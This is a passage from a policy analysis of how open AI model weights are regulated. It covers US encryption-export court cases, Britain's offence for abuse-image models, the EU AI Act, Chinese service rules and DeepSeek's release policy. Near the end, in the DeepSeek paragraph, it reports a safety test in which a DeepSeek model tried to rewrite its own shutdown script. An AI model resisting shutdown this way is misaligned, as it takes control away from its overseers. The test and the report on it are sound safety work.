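The controls also faced challenges in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any new ruling. That year another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source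 code.

Opponents of controls on weights can point out that the government couldn't stop the code from spreading and made honest users less safe by trying. Foreign suppliers also gained from the American restrictions. The argument is stronger for weights in one respect, because the leading open-weight model, Kimi, is Chinese and would still be available if Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights.

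Supporters can answer that encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that is good at hacking can endanger everyone else. One programmer could write PGP at home, but few companies can train a leading model, so the government would have only a few releases to check. This is a good argument for controls before release, but those controls would not affect weights that are already public or that come from companies outside American jurisdiction.

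Bernstein's case is a less certain guide to whether the Constitution protects weights. The judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. These could include clear criteria, a deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge, which would make the system fairer to developers even if courts decide that weights aren't speech.

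### Models made to produce abuse images

Britain has gone furthest in criminalising models themselves. Its law already banned AI-made sexual images of children, but not models fine-tuned to make them. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a model, punishable by up to five years in prison.

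This offence can apply to someone who keeps the weights on a home computer and never uploads anything. The police still have to find the computer, but they don't need to show that the owner made any images with the model. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for this purpose, so the developer of an ordinary image generator doesn't commit it just because others misuse the model. The bill also protects hosts that don't know what they are storing.

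Strict laws on child abuse images can hinder prevention, because a developer who tests whether a model will produce them risks committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests. Testing is particularly useful for open models before release, when the developer can still fix any problems it finds.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Unlike the British offence, the ban also protects adults. But the AI Act mostly regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, so European countries need their own criminal laws to deal with people who make deepfakes at home.

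### China's position

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the publication of weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't involve a public service. A Chinese company that offers the public a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights therefore has duties under these rules, but a programmer in Brazil who downloads the same weights does not.

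The Chinese government has encouraged open releases, which the House report describes as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. State support may not last, though. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a commentary on Chinese developers and EU law, warns that the developers could face limits at home on sending the weights of their most advanced models abroad. Such limits would reduce the world's supply of strong open models more than any of the American bills would, because so many of those models are Chinese.

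DeepSeek has adopted stricter rules of its own, though these are company policy and it can change them at any time. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model online no longer covers publishing its weights, which needs a separate decision. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Publishing weights warrants a separate decision because anyone who downloads them gets the model without the provider's filters. In a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the filters on and in 40% with them off.

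### Who is within reach after release

Once weights are public, most of these rules work only on organisations with something to lose in the country concerned, such as customers, staff or government contracts.

| Rule | Who is still within reach | Who is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Companies selling products that contain the model; stewards of the software that runs it | Probably anyone who publishes only weights |
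| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Developers and major modifiers that do business in the EU | People who make cheap modifications; developers with no European business |
| American procurement bills | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Other American users |
| American export controls | American developers that have not yet published | Foreign developers; anyone who already has a copy |
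| British offence | Anyone in Britain who has, makes or supplies an abuse-image model | People abroad; developers of general image generators |
| Chinese rules on AI services | Companies offering AI to the public in mainland China | Users and hosts abroad |
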